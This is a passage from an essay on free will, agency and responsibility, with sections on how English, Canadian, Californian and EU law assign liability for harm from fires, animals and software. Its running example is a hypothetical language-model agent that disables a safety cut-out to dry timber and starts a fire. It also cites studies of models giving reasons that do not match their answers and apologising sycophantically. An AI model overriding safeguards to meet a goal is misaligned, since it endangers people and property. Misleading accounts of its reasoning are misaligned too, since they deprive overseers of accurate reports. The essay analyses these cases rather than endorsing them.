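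List could answer that the hidden bit is not like the card, because the players would mention the card to explain who won, while nobody would mention the bit to explain the robot's goal. This is a fair point about explanation, but Steward is asking what could happen given everything about the present, including what a good explanation leaves out.

List and Steward use "could have turned right" in different senses. When the bit is 0, the robot could have turned right in List's sense but not in Steward's. Neither sense separates agents from fires. A fire has alternatives in List's sense, and it also has them in Steward's if any of the events that steer it are truly random.

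### McCarthy's simple deterministic free will

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", looked for alternatives inside the decision-making process. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) divides this process into two stages. The system first works out what it could do and what each action would lead to. It then takes the action whose consequences it prefers.

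He expresses this in logic. Let Result(*a*, *s*) be the situation that would follow if the agent did *a* in situation *s*. If there are two possible actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

His example is a greedy man called John, who would have two million dollars after the first action and one million after the second. The Result function gives the outcome of each action, so it doesn't determine which one John will perform. If we add that John prefers more money, it follows that he will perform the first. A deterministic process can therefore use a theory with several possible futures to make its decision. John had an alternative in the sense that he worked out where it would lead and rejected it. This explains how List's choice of drink can be both predictable and a real choice.

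By McCarthy's standard, chess programs have free will, but almost all other programs do not. Unlike List, who excludes a simple chess computer, McCarthy judges by how the program works inside. He also rejects Dennett's view that free will requires complexity. Even a noughts and crosses program has free will if it compares the results of its moves, but not if it looks up the same moves in a table.

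Tables of this kind exist for chess too. Ken Thompson, an American computer scientist, built them for endgames with five or fewer pieces. On McCarthy's account, a program that searches for most of a game and then switches to such a table would stop exercising free will near the end. That may be an acceptable conclusion about free will, but it would be odd to say the program had also stopped being an agent, since it would still be playing to win.

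People lose this kind of free will through practice. A learner driver may consider whether to brake, but an experienced driver brakes without considering the alternative. McCarthy thought that nearly all animal behaviour was like this, and that a frog catching a fly doesn't compare catching it with leaving it alone. On his view, a chess program has free will and a cat probably does not, which is the opposite of what most people would say.

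McCarthy thought that experiments could settle the question for apes. An ape would move a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize would fall past six baffles, each set to deflect it one way or the other, and end up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If an ape practised with 32 of these settings and then got the other 32 right straight away, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the consequences of moving the lever.

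McCarthy also said he would change his mind about frogs if there were evidence that they compare consequences. Tasting a fly would have to activate part of a frog's brain, and looking at two flies would have to activate the same part for each of them in turn before the frog made a consistent choice. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported something similar in rats. Certain brain cells are normally active when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, these cells became active as if it were running ahead, first down one arm and then down the other. This suggests that McCarthy was too quick to rule out most animals, although it doesn't prove that the rat compared what it would find in each arm.

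A language model may write out several possible commands and their likely results before it issues one, which resembles McCarthy's two stages, but the written comparison may not determine which command it issues. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to a new question, but gave other reasons in their written reasoning. To apply McCarthy's test, one would have to find out what happened inside the model.

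McCarthy allows readers to call this "imitation free will" if they don't accept that it is real. His account would be too strict as a condition of agency, because it would exclude the experienced driver when she brakes without deliberating. It is more convincing as a description of deliberate choice, and it shows that a system can have options even if its future is already determined.

### Why agency cannot be purely quantum

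Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a system governed only by quantum processes could not be an agent, although people who hope to find room for agency in physics often turn to quantum mechanics because it seems to involve real randomness. The paper's idea of an agent is similar to McCarthy's idea of free will. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the results of different actions, and reliably take the action that comes out best.

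To compare two actions, an agent has to try out each of them on the model, so it needs two copies. An ordinary computer can easily make them, but a quantum system can't in general copy a state that it doesn't know. A quantum bit can be |0⟩, |1⟩ or a combination *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where the sizes of *a* and *b* determine the odds of finding 0 or 1. Suppose a machine can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that their effect on a combination is the combination of their effects on its parts. Given *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce

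*a*|0⟩|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩|1⟩,

but two real copies would be

*a*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *ab*|0⟩|1⟩ + *ab*|1⟩|0⟩ + *b*²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if *a* or *b* is zero. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem. Approximate copies are possible but poor. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random guess averages 1/2, the best method for making two equally good copies scores 5/6, and the score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies increases.

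Starting with plenty of copies would not solve the problem, because linearity also prevents a purely quantum system from always selecting the better action. In one example from Adlam and colleagues, the system aims to turn a quantum bit into |0⟩ and can either leave the bit alone or flip it. Leaving it alone would give a 75 per cent chance of finding 0. If the system first tries both actions on spare copies and uses the results to choose, the chance is only 62.5 per cent.

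This argument applies only to systems that stay isolated enough to preserve such combinations. Contact with their surroundings normally makes large objects, including cats and computers, behave classically, and classical information is easy to copy. Adlam and colleagues allow an agent's decisions to be partly random, but not entirely so. Their kind of agent needs information that it can copy and consult repeatedly, and ordinary programs have plenty of that.

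The argument also raises a problem for Robert Kane, an American philosopher who held that people shape their own characters through undetermined choices. His typical case is someone torn between doing what is right and doing what suits her. Kane thought chance affects the whole effort of deciding, partly to answer the objection that the outcome would otherwise be luck. If chance came in only after she had compared the two options, the problem would not arise, because she would already have made all the copies she needed. Adlam and colleagues ask how someone in a quantum combination of two intentions could begin to consider a third option, since that would require a new model.

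Kane's defenders could reply that deliberation happens in ordinary, classical brain cells and that random events only disturb it occasionally, much as in Brembs's account of amplified disturbances. This would avoid the copying problem. But a Geiger counter connected to a program could disturb its deliberations in the same way, so this kind of randomness would not give people anything that programs cannot have.

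## Moral responsibility for what software does

Kane looked for undetermined choices because he thought that without them nobody could be ultimately responsible for anything. But the word "responsible" has several senses, and some don't involve choice. A storm can be responsible for a power cut. A head teacher is responsible for a school trip even if she stays at home. A driver who kills a cyclist while texting is responsible in the sense that he deserves blame.

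The storm only caused the harm. The head teacher has to answer for whatever goes wrong on the trip, which means she owes other people an explanation, and perhaps an apology or better precautions. The driver acted badly, in a way that justifies anger at him.

Suppose that a warehouse full of timber burns down one night. It could have happened in any of these ways:

- Lightning started a grass fire, and the wind carried sparks to the roof.
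- The watchman's dog chased a rat and knocked over an oil lamp.
- A script ran the heaters whenever a sensor reported damp air. The sensor stuck, and the heaters ran until one of them caught fire.
- The manager told a language-model agent to get the timber dry by morning. A safety cut-out kept stopping the heaters, so the agent disabled it, and a heater caught fire.

| Cause | Who might have to answer for it | Who might deserve blame |
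|---|---|---|
| Grass fire | Nobody, or whoever should have cleared the dry grass | Nobody, unless someone neglected that job |
| Dog | The watchman | The watchman, if he left the lamp where a dog could easily knock it over |
| Script | The manager and whoever maintained the script | Anyone who knew that the sensor was faulty and did nothing |
| Language-model agent | The manager, the developer and perhaps the agent | Disputed |

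Several people can be responsible for the same fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes John Ladd's point that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's. It also describes accounts on which responsibility is mainly about the duties of a role rather than blame and punishment. On such an account, the manager has to answer for the fire because she was in charge of the building, whatever the agent was or did.

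### Why the dog is not to blame

Steward thinks that only agents can be morally responsible, but she agrees with almost everyone that humans are the only morally responsible animals. She quotes an example from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, in which a kitten causes the death of a neighbour's goldfish. We would blame a cruel youth who drained the goldfish's bowl, but blaming the kitten would be out of place.

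Steward allows that the kitten may be blameless both because it doesn't understand right and wrong and because instinct compels it. But she warns that talk of compulsion can suggest that animals are deterministic mechanisms and that only rational humans are not. On her view, the dog in the warehouse could have gone round the lamp. It is blameless because it didn't know what a burning lamp could do to other people's property.

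List agrees about animals, although he thinks a deterministic system can have alternatives. He treats free will as a descriptive matter and responsibility as a normative one. In his view, an agent with free will is morally responsible only if it also has the capacity for moral cognition, which animals arguably lack. He thinks AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility.

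A lot then depends on what moral cognition is. A language model, unlike a dog, can explain why nobody should disable a safety cut-out to dry some timber. If giving such explanations were enough for moral cognition, many models would already have it. But a student can give the right answers in an ethics exam without letting them affect anything she does, and when people blame her, it is usually for what she does.

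### Resentment and the objective attitude

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson began with how people feel when others hurt them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt. But you will resent it much more in the second case, because resentment is a reaction to the ill will or indifference that an injury reveals. Strawson calls such feelings reactive attitudes. They include gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings, guilt, and indignation on behalf of others.

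Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that an injury didn't come from ill will, but they leave him a person whom others could resent on another occasion. "She's only a child" suggests that resentment is the wrong response to her in general. The watchman offers an excuse of the first kind if he says he thought the lamp was out. If he says it was only the dog, he is naming a culprit that nobody can sensibly resent.

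People take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone who is outside the range of resentment. They see him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may fear him, pity him, negotiate with him or even love him in some ways, but they can't quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with him. People can also take this attitude towards a normal adult for a while, for example to escape the strain of a relationship.

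Strawson argued that determinism doesn't threaten blame. Parents don't treat a small child the way they treat each other, but determinism can't explain the difference, because if it is true, it applies equally to the parents. He thought it would be grotesque to describe growing up as a gradual escape from determinism. He also denied that determinism could imply that everyone is abnormal, or that nobody ever knows what they are doing. In his view, no theory could lead human beings to give up reactive attitudes altogether. If they could give them up, they would have to decide by asking whether human life would be better or worse without these attitudes.

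The last part of this argument is weaker than the rest, because people's inability to stop resenting one another doesn't show that anyone deserves resentment. But the point about children is good, and it applies to software too. If people don't resent the script that burned down the warehouse, the reason can't be that it is deterministic, since they might resent a person in a deterministic world.

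A dog's "guilty look" is poor evidence of remorse, though owners may feel that they resent their dogs and that the dogs know it. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested the look in 14 dogs. Owners told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room. When they came back, the experimenter told them, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had obeyed, and they scolded or greeted it accordingly. The dogs looked guilty more often when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat.

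Language models apologise too. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked several models factual questions, then challenged their answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions, though later models may do so less often. A model's apology, like a dog's guilty look, can therefore be a response to being scolded rather than to having done wrong.

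The manager can give the warehouse agent reasons, which she cannot do with the dog. If she had explained beforehand that a fire would be far worse than damp timber, it might have left the cut-out alone. This looks like more than pretending to reason with it. Strawson's account allows for an intermediate case, because he says that parents must constantly shift between managing a child and treating her as a responsible person. They blame her a little before she fully deserves it, and this helps her become someone who can deserve it. Telling off a frozen model has no such effect, because its next conversation will start without the lesson unless somebody saves the lesson or retrains the model.

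### A mechanism that responds to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base moral responsibility on how an action came about, rather than on how other people react to it. Their account grew out of a kind of example that Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version Steward discusses, Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, a neurosurgeon who also wants Ridley dead, has secretly put a device in Gunnar's brain. If Gunnar wavers, the device will give him an irresistible desire to shoot. Gunnar doesn't waver, and he shoots Ridley without the device doing anything. He seems fully to blame for the shooting, even though he could not have avoided it.

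Steward replies that if the device had taken over, the shooting would have been Cosser's action, so Gunnar did have the alternative of not acting. Fischer concludes instead that responsibility depends on what actually produced the shooting, not on whether Gunnar had alternatives.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza say that, roughly, a person controls an action in the sense relevant to moral responsibility if it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism might be her ordinary deliberation. It is weakly responsive if, in at least one situation, it would lead her to act differently because she had good reason to.

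Responding to just any reason is too weak a test, since a man who would stop lighting fires only if he heard a brass band might pass. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require "moderate" responsiveness. The person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, some of those reasons must be moral, and she must be able to act on at least some of them. The mechanism that produces her action is her own if she has taken responsibility for it, which includes seeing herself as the source of what it does and as a fair target for other people's reactions.

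The script fails completely, because it would have kept the heaters on even if the watchman had been asleep beside them. The dog responds to some reasons. A whistle or a piece of sausage might have kept it away from the lamp, and some dogs respond to a person's distress. But it could not have responded to the fact that the timber belonged to someone else.

Fischer and Ravizza's condition concerns what the same mechanism would do if the reasons were different. An engineer can test this much more directly in the agent than in a person. With the reproducible settings described earlier, she can restore the agent's state and change one sentence in its input. Suppose she adds that the watchman sleeps in the loft. If the agent now leaves the cut-out alone, and does the same when she puts a neighbour's house or a stable at risk, it responds to moral reasons in a fairly regular pattern.

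Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, claims that language models already show something like this, in that they can deliberate and adjust their choices when they get new information or someone points out an inconsistency. Porter concludes that moral reasoning and degrees of free will don't require consciousness. But adjusting an answer in a conversation is weaker evidence than leaving a switch alone, because a model's written reasons may not be what determines its actions. The warehouse test also needs many variations, because a model may have learned to react to the word "sleeps" rather than to the danger.

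It is harder to say whether the mechanism is the model's own. Training gave the model all its dispositions, but that doesn't settle the question, because Fischer and Ravizza accept that a person may be responsible even if someone else engineered their whole outlook. They would still ask whether the model regards itself as a fair target for blame. A model can easily write "I take full responsibility", but Keshet denies that such sentences mean much, because responsibility requires an agent to accept what it says as its own commitment, and a language model's outputs are not commitments. A watchman who promises to put out the lamp gains a new reason to do it and owes people an explanation if he forgets. A model's promise affects what it does only while the promise is still in the text it is processing.

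### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, think these requirements are too strict for moral agency, though not for responsibility. They say a moral agent needs neither free will nor mental states. It must be interactive, meaning it and its environment affect each other, and autonomous, meaning it can change its state without an outside prompt. It must also be adaptable, meaning its experience can change the rules it follows. They count such a thing as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They assess these features at a chosen level of description, much as List assesses alternatives.

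On this view, the dog is a moral agent but the script is not, because nothing that happens to the script can change its rules. The language-model agent probably qualifies if what it picks up during a task counts as a change to its rules. An agent is morally good if everything it does stays within some threshold, such as a limit on the danger it creates, and evil if anything it does crosses that threshold. By this standard, the agent that disabled the cut-out did something evil, even if nobody meant any harm.

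Floridi and Sanders say that such an agent is accountable but not responsible. They use "accountable" to mean that it is the source of the harm and that people may correct it by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. This is weaker than ordinary accountability, because the agent owes the owner of the timber nothing and deleting it doesn't make it explain the harm.

The practical advantage of this vocabulary is that, after the fire, investigators can say the agent's conduct was unacceptable and change it without first finding a guilty human being. But they could do that without the term "moral agent", just as engineers withdraw and modify heaters that catch fire without calling them evil.

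Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, replied in 2006 that computer systems are never moral agents. In her view, action starts from an intention, and computers don't have intentions. Designers give them a purpose, which users then put to use. She still called computers "moral entities" rather than neutral tools, because their design makes some kinds of conduct easy and others hard. The agent could disable the cut-out only because someone had connected it to a system that accepted such a command.

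Her claim about intentions is less secure than in 2006, because some experiments have since found states inside language models that work rather like plans. But the point about design doesn't depend on that claim, because people decided what the agent could access even if it had an intention.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, a question Floridi and Sanders left largely unexplored. Rewriting alone seems unlikely to have this effect, because a designer who releases such a program has decided to let it rewrite itself and can foresee that it may change for the worse.

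There is also some disagreement about whether a dog can share moral responsibility. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses an analogy between a trained service dog and an intelligent machine. It argues that the dog can belong to a network of agents who share moral responsibility, but the machine can't. Few of the philosophers above would go that far. A service dog can be a partner in its owner's life without being to blame for its mistakes.

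### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to be answerable although no person meets the usual conditions for blame. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The maker specifies how it behaves, and an operator who ignores the instructions becomes responsible for the result.
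3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so that neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control everything it does.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

The script leaves no responsibility gap, because anyone could have read it and asked what would happen if the sensor stuck. But nobody wrote a rule for the language-model agent to disable cut-outs. Its network may be frozen, so it isn't exactly the kind of machine Matthias described, but the manager and the developer were in much the same position as the operator and maker in his account.

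Lightning is also beyond anyone's control, but it doesn't leave a gap in responsibility because nobody expects to find a culprit. The agent's case feels different because it disabled the cut-out to dry the timber, and people would have blamed an employee who did that. In 2016 John Danaher called part of the problem a retribution gap, meaning that people will want to punish someone for what a robot has done and find nobody who deserves it.

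Matthias's first premise is open to doubt. People are often to blame for harm they didn't foresee in detail. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a room full of oil lamps can't say which lamp it will knock over, but she knows it may well knock over one. The manager may not have guessed that the agent would disable a cut-out, but she gave it control of the heaters, a deadline and no instructions about safety. If the developer had seen it get round other safeguards in tests, he or she knew even more about the risk.

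In a related reply, Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on what people decide. If nobody understands a machine well enough to answer for it, people can refuse to use it or assign someone in advance to answer for it. She thinks only human beings can be responsible for what technology does, however it develops.

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works on the ethics of robots, denies that such machines act independently. According to a passage that List quotes, humans and robots act together, and the humans "initiate, supervise, and manage the agency of their robotic collaborators". If a burglar sends a six-year-old through a window to open the door, both of them act, but only the burglar is to blame. The manager and her agent could be in a similar relationship, since she wanted dry timber and the agent worked for her.

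This describes the start of the night better than the end. The manager set the goal at six o'clock and went home, and the agent may have sent hundreds of commands before the one that mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that technology also affects how well people can supervise it, because it shapes their decisions. If the agent had messaged her at midnight that the drying was going well, she would have had less reason to check. But if no real supervision was possible, one can ask why she let it run all night near a lot of dry wood.

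The company may also be answerable even if none of its employees did anything wrong. List thinks that well-organised groups can be agents with free will, and he cites Kendy Hess's argument that corporations are morally responsible because they act on reasons of their own. Each engineer may have reasonably assumed that somebody else had tested how the agent handled cut-outs, but the company as a whole could have made sure that somebody tested it.

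In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi considers harms caused by networks of people, programs and organisations in which no single contribution was wrong. He proposes holding every part of the network that contributed to the harm responsible, regardless of intent, unless there is a reason to exempt it. This gives everyone involved a motive to be careful and to monitor the others. But because the proposal separates responsibility from fault, it establishes who must answer for the harm, not who deserves blame.

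These replies leave little reason to think that nobody has to answer for what software does, but they don't prove that someone is always to blame. If the manager gave careful instructions, the developer tested the agent thoroughly, and it still did something no reasonable person would have expected, perhaps nobody is to blame. The same can be true when a careful watchman's well-trained dog knocks over a lamp.

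### Whether responsibility could pass to the machine

Martela sees a different way to fill the gap. According to Aalto University, he thinks moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". He says free will is a key condition for responsibility but not a sufficient one, so agents that have it are only a step closer to being responsible. He also thinks developers pass on their own moral convictions when they tell a system how to behave, and need to know more moral philosophy to do it well.

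An agent can have more responsibility without its developer having less, although the word "move" suggests otherwise. A gang leader's blame for a robbery isn't reduced by the fact that the gang members are also to blame. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* warns of what it calls algorithmic responsibility evasion, in which developers say that the system decided and they did not. To counter this, it denies that present systems have the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. But one could accept that the warehouse agent decided to disable the cut-out and still hold its developer fully answerable for building an agent that would do so.

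The same critics say that a system can't be responsible unless it can feel guilt or pride. Martela doesn't claim in his paper that AI agents feel anything. He writes in the abstract, which Neuroscience News printed with *Does AI Have Free Will?*, that functional free will doesn't imply consciousness.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz compares algorithms with philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. She argues that neither could be a moral agent, because without sentience, the capacity to feel, they would lack moral understanding. An agent that has never felt pain or fear may know that fires hurt people and that hurting people is wrong, just as someone born blind may know that blood is red. On Véliz's view, such an agent would still not really understand what is wrong with burning someone.

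People can condemn kinds of suffering they have never felt, so moral understanding can't require having had the same experience. The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still be to blame for hurting others. Véliz could reply that these people, unlike a zombie, have felt other kinds of suffering. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much feeling moral understanding requires. It is also uncertain whether any AI system has experiences, so Véliz's objection gives a reason not to blame AI systems now but doesn't establish that they could never be to blame.

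Whether it makes sense to blame software depends largely on what blame is for. If blame is meant to make wrongdoers feel guilty, there is no point in blaming something that can't feel. If it is mainly a way of demanding better conduct, it might make sense to blame a system that can respond to the demand. But a manager could simply correct the system, and it isn't clear what resenting it would add.

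### Whom people blame in experiments

People blame machines, whether or not machines deserve it. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a treasure hunt with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Each student found enough objects to win 20 dollars, but Robovie wrongly announced that they had not. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than a vending machine. The researchers were secretly controlling the robot, so these students were blaming it for something people had made it do.

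In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart studied why people blame AI systems. Their 347 participants read about an AI system that used a new fertiliser which might poison people. Participants blamed the system more if they thought it knew about the risk, and they were more likely to think so if it was described as intellectually capable. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more blame they shifted from its user to the system.

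That is some evidence for the worry about evasion, since a company might get less of the blame for what its agent does if it describes the agent as very intelligent. Other results are evidence against it. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about users who produced something harmful with a language model. Participants in Britain blamed these users more than users who had produced it without a model.

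"Blame" may not mean the same thing to everyone who answers such questions. In two experiments in 2021 with 200 participants each, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked separately about eight senses of responsibility. Participants considered advice from either a person or an AI system on whether to release defendants on bail. They blamed the two about equally, saw them equally as causes of the outcome, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they were more inclined to say that the human adviser had a duty to get it right. In another two studies by Lima and colleagues, with 3,559 participants, people wanted to punish automated systems while denying that the systems had mental states. They also didn't expect the punishment to deter anyone or to satisfy a desire for retribution.

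People are less willing to credit machines with free will. List describes the results of one 2024 study of public beliefs as broadly negative. His critics cite work by Joshua Shepherd, who found that people credit humanoid robots with free will only if they assume the robots are conscious. They also cite Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, who traced the effect to emotions such as guilt and pride. These findings fit what Strawson and Véliz would expect, but they don't establish whether people's beliefs about free will are correct.

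A study from 2025 suggests that people are more likely to be dishonest when they delegate to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, many of whom reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they made the reports themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, anywhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than a fifth chose full honesty. Setting a goal let them profit from false reports without telling the machine to lie. The manager who asked for dry timber by morning, and said nothing about the cut-out, may have been in a similar position.

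## How the law treats harm from fires, animals and software

If the owner of the burnt timber sued, the judge would have to decide which person or company should pay. She could do this without a theory of agency, as judges have long done for harm from fires and animals, which nobody can sue. A negligence rule makes people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful and so may not deserve blame.

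### Fire in English law

In *Beaulieu v Finglam* (1401), English judges said that by the custom of the realm, a householder was liable to his neighbours for a fire that spread from his house. He was liable even if a servant or guest had started it, because he had let that person in, but not if it was started by a stranger who had come in against his will. Historians disagree about whether a careful householder also had to pay.

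Parliament softened the rule in 1707, and an act of 1774 that is still in force rules out claims over fires that begin "accidentally". In *Filliter v Phippard* (1847), judges read that word narrowly, holding that the act did not protect someone who had lit a fire on purpose or let one start through negligence.

The best-known English case on strict liability is *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands, a mill owner, had a reservoir built on land in Lancashire, and the water burst through old shafts into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it there at his peril. He compared the water to cattle that get out and eat a neighbour's corn. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, adding that the defendant must have been using the land in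 a "non-natural" way. In 1919 the Court of Appeal applied the rule to a fire that started in a car in a garage.

Judges have since narrowed this strict liability rule. In 1993 the House of Lords limited it to kinds of damage that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), an electrical fire had spread to a tyre dealer's large stock of tyres and destroyed the business next door. The dealer had not been negligent, and the Court of Appeal held that he did not have to pay, because tyres were not exceptionally dangerous and, in any case, the fire had escaped rather than the tyres.

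An occupier can be liable for a fire that nobody started. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an Australian case that English judges follow, lightning set fire to a tall tree. The landowner had the tree cut down but let the fire burn itself out, although he could have put it out with water. A few days later the wind revived the fire, which spread to his neighbours' land. He had to pay because he knew of the danger and could have removed it without much trouble or expense.

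A fire victim in England therefore normally has to show that somebody was careless. The medieval rule about guests partly survives, since an occupier may have to pay for the carelessness of people he lets in. In 1957 the Court of Appeal held a householder liable after contractors used a blowlamp to thaw pipes in a loft and set fire to the house next door.

A company that lets a language-model agent control its heaters looks rather like that householder. But the court could find the contractors negligent because they were people. Software can't be negligent in law, so a judge in the warehouse case would have to look for carelessness in the manager who set the task or the developer who built the agent.

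### Elephants, horses and cats

The Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, divides animals by species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults either are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or are likely to cause severe damage if they cause any. The keeper of such an animal is liable for the damage it causes, even if he was careful and the animal had always been gentle. The few exceptions include cases where the victim was entirely at fault or accepted the risk.

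The older common law was equally strict. In 1957 a court heard a case about a circus elephant called Bullu, who had taken fright at a barking dog and knocked down a booth with a woman inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law classed all elephants as dangerous.

For other species, a keeper is strictly liable only if three conditions hold:

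1. The animal was likely to cause damage of that kind unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood came from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that is usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew about the characteristic.

Unlike a dog that bites everyone, a bitch that bites only when she has puppies is not unusual. But because she is dangerous only at particular times, her keeper is liable if he knew she was dangerous then.

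An animal's keeper can be liable without having foreseen the particular accident. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses, and they broke out of their field onto a main road, where one collided with a car. Nobody found out what had frightened them, and the owners had fenced the field properly. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held the owners liable, because horses bolt like that only when badly frightened and the owners knew this.

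An animal's keeper is usually not liable for harm caused by its ordinary behaviour. In *Buckle v Holmes* (1926), a cat killed a neighbour's pigeons and bantams, and the court held that the owner was not liable because such behaviour is ordinary for cats. The same reasoning would probably apply to the watchman's dog. Most dogs would chase a rat, so the owner of the timber would have to show that the watchman was careless to leave a lamp where the dog could knock it over.

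These rules apply whether or not an elephant or a cat is an agent. But the act does depend on facts that matter to the debate about agency, because it distinguishes the traits of a species from those of an individual animal and makes some keepers liable because of what they knew.

### A chatbot's promise and California's answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

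In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He said it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

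The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that Air Canada barely explained, though news reports often present it as the airline's own wording. Air Canada also told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, and he could decide the case without knowing whether it was a simple script or a language model. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Because it rests on negligence, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

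Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier version of the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had successfully argued that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Supporters wanted to rule out this defense before anyone succeeded with it. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done. The final version therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

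The developer of the warehouse agent could not argue in its defence in a Californian court that the agent had disabled the cut-out by itself. But the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this, or that the manager was more to blame for leaving the agent in charge all night. The law doesn't create any new right to compensation, so the owner of the timber would still have to prove his case.

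### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

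A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harmful behaviour, so a program's unpredictability is no excuse.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The outcome could depend on how a court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that the warehouse agent would disable that particular cut-out, but tests might easily have shown that it tended to get round safeguards.

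Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. That would be hard for someone who can't examine a neural network, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If proving a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court must also presume it once the victim has shown it to be likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

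Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, so it wouldn't cover the timber if it was a business's stock. Financial loss alone isn't enough, so a passenger in Moffatt's position would have to rely on other law.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced in this process and Spain as at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft law. In Britain, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software and AI systems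 as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Law Commission's final report.

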